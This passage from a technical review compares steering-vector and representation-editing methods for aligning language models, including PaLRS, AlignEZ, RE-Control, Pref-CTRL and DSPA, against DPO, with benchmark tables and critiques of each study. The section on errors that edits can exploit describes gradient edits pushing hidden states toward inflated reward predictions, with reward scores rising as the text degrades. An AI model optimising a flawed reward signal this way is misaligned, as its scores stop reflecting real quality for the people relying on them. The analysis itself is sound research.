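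The main test covered cultural knowledge in 15 settings, for example whether a model distinguishes Moroccan customs from Egyptian ones. The table shows Gemma-2-2B's average results on a mix of prompts that name the country and prompts that leave it implicit. A language model graded the open-ended answers from 0 to 10.

| Language | Multiple choice, unsteered (%) | BiPO | YaPO | Open-ended, unsteered | BiPO | YaPO |
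|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.7 | 39.0 | 50.4 | 6.55 | 6.89 | 6.39 |
| Spanish | 24.8 | 29.2 | 39.3 | 5.57 | 5.89 | 5.85 |
| Portuguese | 24.1 | 28.9 | 41.7 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 5.62 |
| Arabic | 19.3 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.27 |
| Hindi | 31.0 | 32.3 | 56.8 | 4.24 | 4.46 | 5.21 |

YaPO beats BiPO by 2.5 to 24.5 points on multiple choice, but its advantage mostly disappears when the model writes its own answers. In English, YaPO's open-ended score is lower than the unsteered model's. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, BiPO is slightly ahead on the Arabic multiple-choice questions (26.5% to 25.6%).

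YaPO also trained much faster. Its loss fell below 0.1 within 150 steps, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600. The open-ended results suggest that a lower loss on preference pairs is a poor predictor of writing quality.

Bounhar and colleagues also tested hallucination, jailbreaking, wealth-seeking and power-seeking, on which CAA's simple average scored higher overall (1.90) than YaPO (1.76) or BiPO (1.68). They found that CAA's accuracy often collapsed once the steering strength passed a narrow range. Still, CAA's higher score means that Cao and colleagues' case against averages may not hold for every model and behaviour.

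### PaLRS, which extracts a vector from 100 pairs

La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*, return to averages and claim better results than DPO. Their method, PaLRS, trains nothing:

1. Take 100 preference pairs and run each answer through the model without its question.
2. Record the hidden states at the chat-template tokens that follow the answer, in layers between 30% and 90% of the way through the network.
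3. For each token position and layer, subtract the average over rejected answers from the average over chosen ones.
4. Select the difference that points most strongly along the average hidden state for chosen answers, and rescale it to the length of that average.
5. During inference, add $\alpha$ times the result to every token's hidden state at the selected layer.

Because of the rescaling, $\alpha=0.8$ means a steering vector 80% as long as the average chosen state. The best values of $\alpha$ ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, and every model showed signs of oversteering at 1.0.

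La Cava and Tagarelli made one vector from pairs about mathematics and another from pairs about code. They tested the vectors on small subsets of standard benchmarks, mainly GSM8K and HumanEval, which is a set of short programming problems.

| Model | Earlier training | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, mathematics vector | HumanEval, before | HumanEval, code vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | SFT and RLHF | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
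| Llama 3B | SFT and RLHF | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Llama 8B | SFT and RLHF | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | SFT | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| OLMo 7B | SFT, DPO and further reinforcement learning | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Scores on five benchmarks outside mathematics and code changed little on average. The largest drop was about 3%, for Llama 3B. In two of the smaller models, though, a vector that improved one skill weakened the other. The mathematics vector lowered Llama 3B's HumanEval score from 0.60 to 0.56, and the code vector lowered Llama 1B's GSM8K score from 0.34 to 0.31.

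On GSM8K, PaLRS beat versions of the same models trained with DPO and SimPO by 2% to 29%, except on Llama 1B, where it tied with SimPO. On HumanEval, where SimPO was the stronger competitor, PaLRS beat it on four of the five models and tied on Llama 8B. Producing the mathematics vector for Llama 8B took about 25 seconds, compared with 2,444 seconds for DPO.

These margins reflect the weakness of the DPO and SimPO runs more than the strength of PaLRS. They imply that the competing version of Llama 3B scored about 0.62 on GSM8K, the same as before training, and that Mistral's scored about 0.41, worse than before. The training settings help explain these poor results. With 100 preference pairs, a batch size of 32 and three passes over the data, DPO updated the weights only about ten times. It made about 16 updates with 1,000 pairs and about 39 with 10,000. Around half of these updates were warm-up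 steps, during which the learning rate was still rising.

La Cava and Tagarelli, by contrast, tuned PaLRS's settings for each model and task. They searched over token positions, layers, strengths and random samples of 100 pairs, and reported the best combination. They do not describe a separate set of questions for making this choice, so some of the gain may come from picking settings that happened to suit the test questions. The risk is greatest for small gains, such as OLMo's two points in mathematics, because the benchmark subsets have an average error of up to 2%.

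The experiments also tested a narrow kind of preference. A correct answer to a sum is "preferred" in a much simpler sense than a tactful answer to a medical question, and the experiments did not test helpfulness in conversation or harmlessness. Four of the five models had already been through preference training. Only Mistral had stopped at supervised fine-tuning, and its tests also covered only specific skills. PaLRS may improve such skills in a finished model with little compute, but these results are weak evidence that it can replace DPO.

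### AlignEZ, which needs no human labels

In *Alignment, Simplified*, Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024) start from pretrained models that have had no supervised fine-tuning or preference training, and they use no human preference data. Their method, AlignEZ, prompts the model to describe the traits of a helpful agent and a harmful one, then to answer each query in both styles. It discards pairs whose answers are too similar.

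The remaining pairs are noisy. For Llama 1B and 8B, a separate reward model scored the supposedly helpful answer higher in 56% to 72% of cases, depending on the task. Generating more pairs made them less varied and lowered their quality, so Adila and colleagues think producing them in bulk for DPO would be counterproductive.

AlignEZ uses more than one vector. At each layer it subtracts the states for harmful answers from those for helpful answers, then applies singular value decomposition, which finds the main axes along which the differences vary. For each query it keeps a subset of these axes. It then changes the state $x$ along each remaining axis $\theta$ in turn:

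$$x\leftarrow x+\alpha\,f(\langle x,\theta\rangle)\,\theta.$$

The inner product $\langle x,\theta\rangle$ measures how far the state lies along the axis. To add helpful content, AlignEZ uses $\alpha=1$ and $\tanh$, which limits each change to between $-1$ and $1$. To remove harmful content, it uses $\alpha=-1$ and ReLU, so it subtracts only positive components. Adila and colleagues edited the five layers where the query overlapped most with the axes.

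It isn't obvious why AlignEZ's edit should move a state toward helpfulness. Singular value decomposition doesn't identify which end of an axis is the helpful one, and swapping the helpful and harmful answers in every pair would produce the same axes. The $\tanh$ edit enlarges the state's component along each axis in whichever direction it already points, turning 0.5 into about 0.96 and $-0.5$ into about $-0.96$. A test with swapped labels would show how much of AlignEZ's benefit comes from the preferences.

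GPT-4 compared the edited models with the originals on four types of task: mathematics and coding, common sense, writing, and resisting harmful requests. Across four models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, AlignEZ won more often than it lost in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. Its average margin of wins over losses was 7.2 percentage points. CAA, which builds its vectors from human-labelled pairs, was less consistent. It came out ahead in only nine combinations, but its average margin was slightly higher, at 7.4 points, because it won a few of them by very large margins.

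Because AlignEZ starts with unaligned models, its experiments come closer than those on PaLRS to testing a replacement for preference training. But an unaligned model is easy to beat. In one comparison, the pretrained Llama 3B with AlignEZ scored higher on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour combined than the RLHF-trained version, even though the latter was prompted to show all three. However, the scores came from automatic reward models, and humour is not a standard aim of RLHF.

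Adila and colleagues also combined AlignEZ with DPO on Mistral-7B. DPO on 1% of the UltraFeedback preference data, followed by AlignEZ, matched DPO on 25% of the data. This suggests that adding AlignEZ to preference training can reduce the need for labels, but it doesn't show that the combination matches a full, well-tuned DPO run.

### Vectors, adapters and weights under one objective

Most of these comparisons change the training objective, the amount of training and the kind of intervention all at once. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate the kind of intervention from the objective. A linear layer computes $Wh+b$, where $W$ is a weight matrix and $b$ a fixed vector called the bias, and they write every intervention as

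$$(W+m\,\Delta W)h+(b+m\,\Delta b),$$

where $m$ sets the strength. A steering vector changes only the bias, so it adds the same shift to every hidden state. LoRA changes $W$ by a low-rank matrix, and its shift depends on $h$. Ordinary fine-tuning of the layer can change all of $W$ and $b$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, that is about 16.8 million parameters, against 65,536 for LoRA at rank 8 and 4,096 for a vector.

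Xu and colleagues trained all three forms on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using the RePS objective and, separately, plain supervised fine-tuning. The targets were psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten concepts from *AxBench*. They paired each question with one answer that showed the target and one that showed its opposite. They define "preference" as the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, and "utility" as the log-odds of their combined probability.

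For example, if the two answers have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, preference is $\log 3\approx1.10$ and utility is $\log(0.08/0.92)\approx-2.44$. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.03 and 0.002, preference rises to 2.71 but utility falls to $-3.41$. The model now favors the target more strongly but is less likely to write either answer.

Vectors, adapters and weight updates produced curves of very similar shape. Preference at first rose roughly in proportion to $m$, then leveled off. Utility peaked close to $m=0$ and declined as $m$ moved further from zero in either direction. Xu and colleagues suggest that utility declines because hidden states normally stay near a limited region that the later layers can decode, and any strong intervention moves them out of it.

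The utility measure is imperfect because it would also fall if the model began to favour a third, equally good answer. The targets were narrow, and both models had already been instruction-tuned. Within those limits, the experiment gives no reason to expect a vector to reduce performance less than an adapter trained on the same objective. The vector's advantages are that it has far fewer parameters and that an operator can easily change its strength or remove it.

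## RE-Control, which edits hidden states with a learned value function

Kong, Wang and colleagues introduced RE-Control in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (NeurIPS 2024). It computes a new edit to the hidden state for each token, whereas a steering vector applies the same edit at every token, whatever the model has written so far. They train a small network, called a value function, to predict the finished answer's reward from a hidden state. While the model writes, they use this network's gradient to adjust the hidden state just before the model picks each token, without changing the language model's weights.

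### Text generation as a controlled system

Control theory studies systems that change state over time and that an operator can steer, such as a robot or an aircraft. Kong and colleagues describe a language model as such a system. Its state at step $t$ consists of $o_t$, the hidden state after the last layer, and the keys and values that the attention layers have stored for earlier tokens. The model samples a token from $o_t$, adds it to the text and computes the next state. The random choice of token corresponds to random disturbances in a physical system, such as gusts of wind.

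RE-Control adds a control signal $u_t$ to the state. The aim is to find the signals that achieve

$$\max_{u_1,\dots,u_T}\;\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|u_t\|^2,$$

where $R$ is the reward of the finished answer and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for large edits. The framework allows edits to any part of the state, but in the experiments Kong and colleagues edit only $o_t$. The model then samples its next token from $\mathrm{softmax}(W(o_t+u_t))$, where $W$ is the matrix that turns the final hidden state into a score for every token. No layers come after this point, so the edit influences the rest of the answer only through the token the model picks.

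### Training the value function

The training data come from the unedited model:

1. The model writes an answer to each training prompt.
2. A reward model, like the one in RLHF, scores the finished answer.
3. The researchers save the score and the hidden state at every token.

Only finished answers have a score, so the value function has to learn what an unfinished answer is worth. The Bellman equation, a standard tool of reinforcement learning, supplies the rule:

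$$V(s_t)=\begin{cases}\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big] & \text{if the answer continues,}\\ r(x,y) & \text{if it ends at } t.\end{cases}$$

The value of a state is the average value of the states that can follow it. If half of the continuations from some point receive a reward of 2 and the other half receive 0, the value at that point is 1. Training minimises the squared difference between the value predicted at each token and the value predicted at the next one. At the last token, the actual reward takes the place of the next prediction. Over repeated passes through the data, the reward affects predictions at earlier and earlier tokens, back to the beginning of each answer.

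These values assume that the model will finish the answer without further edits. A fuller version of the method would collect new answers with the edits applied, retrain the value function and repeat. Kong and colleagues stop after one round to stay close to the original model, so the value function never trains on answers produced with edits.

### Editing one token

During inference, $u_t$ starts at zero, and RE-Control repeats the update

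$$u_t\leftarrow u_t+\alpha\,\nabla V(o_t+u_t)$$

$n$ times. The gradient $\nabla V$ is the direction in which the predicted reward rises fastest, and $\alpha$ is the step size.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the easiest way to lie one's way to the top of an organization. Both with and without RE-Control, Vicuna's answer begins by denying that there is an easy way, and the two answers differ after the word "as". The unedited model continues with "it ultimately depends" and lists deceptive tactics, while the model with RE-Control continues with "ethical and honest behavior".

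Suppose the hidden state at this point has only two numbers, $o=(2,1)$, which are the model's scores for two candidate tokens, "it" and "ethical" in that order. Let the value function be linear, $V(o)=-0.6\,o_1+0.8\,o_2$, so its gradient is $(-0.6,\,0.8)$ everywhere. With $\alpha=0.5$, each update adds $(-0.3,\,0.4)$ to the state.

| Updates | State | Predicted reward | Probability of "ethical" |
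|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | −0.4 | 27% |
| 1 | (1.7, 1.4) | 0.1 | 43% |
| 2 | (1.4, 1.8) | 0.6 | 60% |
| 30 | (−7, 13) | 14.6 | over 99.99% |

The model then samples a token and computes the next hidden state, and the procedure starts again from $u=0$. With a linear value function, every token would get the same edit, which amounts to a steering vector. The gradient of a network with two or three layers depends on the state, so the edit can differ from token to token.

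The last row shows why the number and size of the updates matter. If the answers in the training data earned rewards between −2 and 2, a prediction of 14.6 is an extrapolation to a state unlike any the value function was trained on. An edit can be no longer than the number of updates $n$ times the step size $\alpha$ times the largest gradient along the way, so small values of $n$ and $\alpha$ limit the edit in place of the penalty $\lambda$. Kong and colleagues chose both values using 1,000 held-out prompts. For Vicuna, they used 30 updates of size 0.5 on one dataset and 50 of size 1.0 on the other. For Falcon-7B, they used 200 updates of size 0.2.

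### Results against prompts, fixed vectors and controlled decoding

The experiments used two preference datasets: HH-RLHF, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, and SHP, which pairs Reddit comments that users rated as more and less helpful. GPT-4 compared each model's answers, capped at 128 tokens, with the preferred answers in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won. "Controlled decoding" stands for two methods that use reward scores to adjust the probabilities of candidate tokens, and the table shows the better of their results.

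| Model and dataset | Unedited | Prompt asking for helpful answers | Fixed vector | Controlled decoding | RE-Control | RE-Control with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 57.6 | 66.0 | 64.3 | 74.6 | 75.6 | 80.3 |
| Falcon-7B, HH-RLHF | 42.3 | 52.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 58.0 | 62.6 |
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | 40.3 | 56.6 | 49.3 | 55.6 | 58.0 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, SHP | 56.3 | 59.6 | 57.0 | 64.0 | 71.0 | 77.0 |

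RE-Control beats the fixed vector by 5 to 14 points, which supports choosing edits token by token. Its lead over controlled decoding on Vicuna and HH-RLHF is one point on 300 prompts, which could easily be chance. The version Kong and colleagues tested edits the hidden state after the last layer, which only changes token probabilities. That doesn't fit their suggestion that RE-Control does better than controlled decoding because editing hidden states is more flexible than changing token probabilities.

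A two-sentence prompt compares better with RE-Control on the reward model's average score than on win rate. RE-Control is built to raise that score, but the prompt raised it more for Falcon, from 3.44 to 4.01, compared with 3.51 for RE-Control. For Vicuna on SHP, the score rose from −5.68 to −4.83 with the prompt and to −5.38 with RE-Control. Using both together gave the highest win rate in every row.

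The paper measures text quality in two ways. Diversity is the product of the shares of two-, three- and four-token sequences that are distinct, so repetitive text scores low. Coherence is the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the answer, so off-topic answers score low. Neither measures whether an answer is correct. RE-Control left both scores nearly unchanged. For Vicuna on HH-RLHF, diversity went from 0.816 to 0.824 and coherence from 0.568 to 0.579.

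Longer answers may also account for some of the wins. When a user asked for help hiding a gun, partly for criminal purposes, the unedited model refused in one sentence. With RE-Control, it gave the same refusal and added advice on the law and safe handling. GPT-4's instructions were to reward detail, among other qualities, and none of the measures corrects for length.

### Comparison with PPO and DPO

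Kong and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters on Vicuna with PPO and DPO. On HH-RLHF, the average reward was 6.21 for RE-Control, 6.09 for PPO and 6.05 for DPO, and RE-Control scored slightly higher on diversity and coherence. Kong and colleagues call RE-Control a competitive alternative to fine-tuning. However, comparing methods by reward favours RE-Control, because its value function learns to predict scores from the reward model used in the evaluation, while DPO never uses that model.

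*Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) later compared RE-Control with DPO using both reward and judge models. For Vicuna on HH-RLHF, RE-Control again had a higher average reward than DPO (−5.41 versus −5.59, with a different reward model), but all three judge models gave DPO the higher win rate, by 3 to 8 points. Across two models and two datasets, DPO had the higher win rate in 11 of 12 comparisons.

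### Pref-CTRL, which adds preference pairs

RE-Control's value function learns from one score per answer and never compares two answers to the same prompt. Pref-CTRL keeps the editing procedure and adds two terms to the training loss. The first is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Margin}}=-\log\sigma\big(V(s^{\mathrm{chosen}})-V(s^{\mathrm{rejected}})\big),$$

where each $s$ is the hidden state at the end of an answer. This is the Bradley–Terry loss from reward modelling, applied to hidden states. The second, $\big(V(s^{\mathrm{own}})-V(s^{\mathrm{chosen}})\big)^2$, pulls the value of the model's own answer toward that of the chosen one. Ashrafi and colleagues intend it to prevent over-optimisation.

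The second term partly works against the original loss. If the reward model gives the model's own answer a reward of 1 and the value function gives the chosen answer a value of 2, the original loss pulls the value of the model's answer toward 1, while the second term pulls it toward 2. This flattens the value function, which may explain why the second term restrains the edits. With the margin term alone, the win rate was sometimes lower than RE-Control's. For Vicuna on HH-RLHF, for example, it was 82.5% with one judge, compared with 85.4% for RE-Control.

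The table gives average rewards and win rates averaged over the three judges (a Llama model, a DeepSeek model, and GPT-5.1). Hermes-3-8B is a fine-tuned Llama 3.1.

| Model and dataset | Win rate (%), RE-Control | Pref-CTRL | DPO | Reward, RE-Control | Pref-CTRL | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | 62.3 | 65.7 | 66.3 | −2.65 | −2.45 | −2.34 |
| Hermes-3-8B, SHP | 71.8 | 72.7 | 76.1 | −2.30 | −2.17 | −2.15 |
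| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 80.2 | 81.0 | 85.1 | −5.41 | −5.29 | −5.59 |
| Hermes-3-8B, HH-RLHF | 80.9 | 81.2 | 80.4 | −4.32 | −4.27 | −4.30 |

Pref-CTRL beats RE-Control in all 12 comparisons, but by 1.6 points or less in ten of them. Ashrafi and colleagues mark 11 of the 12 gains as statistically significant, including three of 0.2 points. With 1,000 test prompts, 0.2 points is a net difference of two answers, which is too few to be statistically significant. The gains are steadier on datasets that the value function was not trained on, at about two points each on PKU-SafeRLHF (questions on harmful subjects) and Nectar (ranked answers from many models).

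On HH-RLHF with Hermes, two of the three judges preferred conditional activation steering (CAST) to RE-Control. CAST applies a steering vector only to prompts that meet a condition. It needs no gradient steps during inference, so this result weakens the case for the more elaborate RE-Control.

### Errors that the edits can exploit

Gradient steps move the hidden state toward a higher predicted reward, and they will reach states where the prediction is too high as readily as states that lead to good answers. The value function may mispredict the reward model's score, or the reward model itself may be wrong, as can happen in RLHF.

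Kong and colleagues varied the step size and the number of updates on 1,000 prompts. As the step size grew, the average reward rose and then fell, which they attribute to inaccurate control signals. As the number of updates grew, the reward rose, fell and rose again, while diversity and coherence dropped to nearly zero. The late rise suggests a problem with the reward model, because its score increased as the text got worse. The win rate with GPT-4 as judge also rose and then fell as the number of updates grew.

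During peer review, Kong and colleagues used another public reward model for SHP, found it unreliable and replaced it.

Limiting the length of an edit gives only rough protection. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, point out that edits of equal length can change token probabilities by very different amounts. In the two-token example above, adding $(0.71,\,0.71)$ raises both scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, while adding $(-0.71,\,0.71)$, which is just as long, raises the probability of "ethical" from 27% to 60%. Their method instead penalises an edit according to its estimated effect on the probabilities. This keeps the output closer to that of the original model, but it can't correct a reward model that gives higher scores to the wrong answers.

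### Where the cost goes

RE-Control does not train the language model, but it still needs a reward model, which DPO does not. The reward model used for the SHP dataset has 13 billion parameters, more than any of the language models it was used to align, and training it still requires collecting human preferences.

The value function also needs a large dataset of its own. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, object that RE-Control used 349,000 prompts from SHP to train it, which takes storage and training time. Kong and colleagues also report 349,000 training examples for SHP, with one sampled answer for each, though several examples may share a Reddit post. For HH-RLHF the number is 161,000. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes at half precision, so if every SHP answer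 ran to 128 tokens, the saved states would fill about 370 gigabytes. A developer who switches to another language model has to collect the states again, because the value function takes one particular model's hidden states as input.

Each generated token then costs more. The next table gives the hours needed to answer the test prompts in batches.

| Model and dataset | Unedited | RE-Control | Increase |
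|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 0.60 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Falcon-7B, HH-RLHF | 0.67 | 1.93 | 188% |
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | 0.13 | 0.21 | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B, SHP | 0.13 | 0.21 | 62% |

Kong and colleagues call the difference negligible at a batch size of 32, but these figures do not support that. The value function is tiny compared with the language model, but RE-Control runs it forward and backward at every update. For Vicuna on HH-RLHF, it has roughly 34 million parameters, and by a rough count 30 updates add about 30% to the arithmetic for each token. Pref-CTRL uses 100 updates. Controlled decoding was far slower, at 12 to 48 hours, partly because one version could not process prompts in batches. Kong and colleagues recommend fine-tuning for users who need fast answers, and RE-Control for those who lack the resources to fine-tune or who change objectives often. The choice also depends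 on how many answers the model will write.

Other researchers have tried to do without the value function. Kanai and colleagues add random noise to the final hidden states, generate a batch of complete answers, score them with a reward model, and shift the noise toward values that produced high-scoring answers. They report higher rewards than RE-Control without collecting training data in advance. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) also avoids training a value model. It refines its samples step by step toward the distribution that RLHF would ideally produce. Both methods shift computation from training to inference, and Kanai and colleagues' method must generate and score many full answers for each one the user sees.

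## DSPA, which edits sparse features chosen for each prompt

Dynamic SAE Steering for Preference Alignment (DSPA), which Wedgwood and colleagues released in March 2026, adapts its edits to the context as RE-Control does, but without a reward model, value function or gradient steps. It counts how often sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are active in chosen and rejected answers, stores the differences in a table, and uses the table to choose which features to edit for each new prompt. Researchers can inspect the features DSPA changes, most of which concern conversational manner.

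### The map from prompts to answers

DSPA uses two SAEs, each with about 16,000 features. The input SAE reads the prompt at an early layer, and DSPA edits the features of the output SAE at a later layer. These are layers 7 and 24 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, 9 and 39 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, and 9 and 18 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. Wedgwood and colleagues prefer late layers for editing because previous research found that features there have more influence on the text.

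A feature's density is the share of tokens on which it is active. If a feature is active on 10 of an answer's 50 tokens, its density is 0.2. Each prompt feature $i$ has a gate $g_i(x)$, which equals 1 if the feature's density in prompt $x$ is high compared with other training prompts, and 0 otherwise. The map $A$ has one row per prompt feature and one column per output feature:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g_i(x_k)\big(\tilde\rho_j(x_k,y_{w,k})-\tilde\rho_j(x_k,y_{l,k})\big).$$

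Here $\tilde\rho_j$ is the density of output feature $j$ in an answer, and $y_{w,k}$ and $y_{l,k}$ are the chosen and rejected answers of pair $k$. Computing $A$ requires only averaging, not training.

A toy model has two prompt features, "asks for instructions" and "concerns health", and three output features. For each of four preference pairs, the table lists the gates and each output feature's density in the chosen answer minus its density in the rejected one.

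| Pair | Instructions gate | Health gate | Polite filler | First-person opinion | Topic words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

For each prompt feature, DSPA adds up the differences in the pairs where its gate is 1 and divides by four:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}-0.15&-0.10&0.10\\0&-0.20&0.05\end{pmatrix}.$$

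The top row is for "asks for instructions" and the bottom row is for "concerns health". If a new prompt only asks for instructions, the lowest score is −0.15, so DSPA suppresses polite filler. If it only concerns health, DSPA suppresses first-person opinion. If it does both, the rows add up to $(-0.15,\,-0.30,\,0.15)$, and opinion again has the lowest score. In practice, DSPA adds the rows of the 32 densest features in the prompt and suppresses the 16 output features with the lowest totals.

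### The edit at each token

As the model writes, DSPA checks which of the selected features are active at the current token. It changes the activation $f_j$ of each of those to

$$\max(f_j-\alpha M,\;0),$$

where $M$ is the largest activation of any output feature at that token and $\alpha$ is 0.2. In the toy model, suppose that DSPA has selected polite filler and that the three activations at some token are $(3, 0, 10)$. Then $\alpha M=2$, and filler drops from 3 to 1. The SAE's decoder converts this change of −2 into a vector, which DSPA adds to the hidden state. At a token with activations $(1, 0, 10)$, filler drops to 0 and no further. At one with $(0, 4, 10)$, filler is already inactive and DSPA changes nothing.

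DSPA can also promote the features with the highest scores, but promotion alone worked worse than suppression. Combining them helped Gemma-2-9B at some choices of layer and hurt Gemma-2-2B. Suppression is safer at high strengths because it stops at zero, whereas promotion has no upper limit. The main experiments therefore use only suppression.

The toy map also shares a flaw with the real one. Its −0.10 for opinion in the "instructions" row comes entirely from pair 2, which also concerned health. Wedgwood and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that rows mix like this whenever prompt features tend to occur together. They tried one correction that separates the rows and another that adjusts for how much each output feature varies, but neither improved the scores. One of the assumptions also fitted the data poorly, so they use the theory to motivate the design and do not claim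 that it holds for real features.

### Results on three models

The starting models had supervised fine-tuning on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues but no preference training, so the experiments test DSPA as a replacement for DPO. Both methods used about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives MT-Bench scores for the Gemma models, averaged over the published scores for the eight subject categories.

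| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.91 | 4.39 |
| Prompt asking for good answers | 3.81 | 4.60 |
| Fixed direction in the hidden states | 4.32 | 4.47 |
| Same SAE features for every prompt | 3.49 | 4.33 |
| DSPA | 4.39 | 4.95 |
| DPO | 4.36 | 4.94 |

DSPA matched DPO on these two models. On Qwen3-8B, it improved on the starting model's score of 4.12, but DPO did clearly better on both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. DSPA's results were generally weaker on AlpacaEval. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, DSPA raised the win rates of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, but Gemma-2-9B did worse with DSPA than with a prompt or no intervention. Scores on five multiple-choice benchmarks changed little.

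Tuning may explain part of the difference between the two benchmarks. Wedgwood and colleagues chose the layers, the number of features and the strength by comparing scores on MT-Bench but not AlpacaEval, though they used a cheaper judge than in the main results. They did not tune the DPO baseline extensively, and they acknowledge that it could probably do better.

On Gemma-2-2B, DSPA's overall gain came from two of the eight categories. Roleplay rose from 4.05 to 6.60 and writing from 4.17 to 6.05. The average over the other six fell slightly, from 3.84 to 3.74, with the largest loss in extracting information from a text. Gemma-2-9B improved in all eight categories.

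Steering the same SAE features for every prompt lowered the scores, which Wedgwood and colleagues take as evidence that features must be chosen for each prompt. But that baseline also used a different strength setting, and DSPA's choices vary less than its design suggests. Only 83 of the 16,000 output features are among the 16 lowest in any row of the Gemma-2-9B map. Suppressing the same 16 features for every prompt, with everything else in DSPA unchanged, would show how much the per-prompt lookup contributes.

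### Learning from 250 pairs

Wedgwood and colleagues repeated the comparison with only 250 preference pairs and added RAHF's SCIT variant, which trains an adapter toward preferred hidden states. The last column shows results on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description.

| Model | Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) | MMLU (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
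|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | DSPA | 3.95 | 16.81 | 48.0 | 74.2 |
| | RAHF | 3.71 | 19.13 | 45.8 | 68.8 |
| | DPO | 3.91 | 15.42 | 47.9 | 74.0 |
| | Fixed direction | 3.97 | 15.80 | 48.0 | 74.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | DSPA | 4.82 | 21.27 | 60.9 | 77.5 |
| | RAHF | 4.63 | 22.64 | 58.8 | 73.6 |
| | DPO | 4.10 | 16.52 | 60.5 | 77.6 |
| | Fixed direction | 4.47 | 20.62 | 60.5 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | DSPA | 4.69 | 18.20 | 71.1 | 72.5 |
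| | RAHF | 4.52 | 23.48 | 71.3 | 72.4 |
| | DPO | 4.34 | 16.84 | 71.3 | 71.7 |
| | Fixed direction | 4.51 | 14.34 | 71.2 | 71.6 |

With every model, DSPA scores higher than RAHF on MT-Bench but lower on AlpacaEval. RAHF also weakens the Gemma models, which score about two points lower on MMLU and four to five points lower on HellaSwag than they do with the other methods. The original RAHF experiments on Llama 2 did not show this drop, and it doesn't appear on Qwen3-8B. Overfitting may be the cause, since the published settings list 64 passes over the data for RAHF's first stage.

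With 100 pairs, tested only on Gemma-2-2B, DSPA's MT-Bench score held steady while RAHF's fell sharply. But DSPA had already lost almost all of its gain from the full dataset at 250 pairs, where it scored 3.95 compared with the starting model's 3.91. The result for Gemma-2-9B is stronger, because DSPA kept more than three-quarters of its gain with 250 pairs.

Wedgwood and colleagues also argue on statistical grounds that small samples suffice, because features common in prompts get reliable averages quickly. Their bound is too loose to support this. For a prompt feature whose gate is 1 in all 250 pairs, it guarantees with 95% probability only that every entry in the row is within 0.33 of its true value. An error that large would obscure every entry in the toy map. If DSPA works with 250 pairs, it is probably because the same few output features differ between chosen and rejected answers almost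 regardless of the prompt.

The experiment was low-data only in its preference labels, which came from 250 pairs. Wedgwood and colleagues had already fine-tuned both SAEs on all the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, including the chosen and rejected answers, though without labels showing which was which. A developer with only the 250 pairs could therefore not reproduce the setup exactly.

### What the map costs to build

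Running a model over a text takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training on it takes about six. DSPA runs the model over the prompt alone, the prompt with the chosen answer, and the prompt with the rejected answer. If the prompt and both answers are 1,000 tokens each, that makes 5,000 tokens and 10,000 operations per parameter. DPO trains on the two combinations of prompt and answer, which have 4,000 tokens, and also runs the reference model over them, for a total of 32,000 operations per parameter. By this count, DPO needs 3.2 times as much computation as DSPA. A similar count for RAHF gives 4.47 times.

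The difference in actual running time was larger. On Gemma-2-9B with one Nvidia H200 GPU, building the map took 46 minutes and used at most 33.1 GB of memory. RAHF took 8 hours and 50 minutes, 11.5 times as long, and used up to 140.8 GB. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that padding and RAHF's more complicated training loop account for the rest of the difference.

For Qwen3-8B, DPO took nearly 12 hours on four L40S GPUs, or about 48 GPU-hours. DSPA took about 0.8 hours on one L40S, which is about one-sixtieth of DPO's GPU-hours. It obtained about 53% of DPO's improvement on MT-Bench and 39% of its improvement on AlpacaEval. That may be worthwhile for a research group that can't afford the DPO run, but a company about to serve a model to millions of people would probably pay for DPO's larger improvement, since 48 GPU-hours is a small expense at that scale.

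Wedgwood and colleagues warn that this was not a controlled comparison, because the two runs used the hardware differently. The estimated ratio of 3.2 is much closer to the difference in what the two methods require. The remaining factor of about 19 is due as much to hardware use and software as to anything inherent in DPO.

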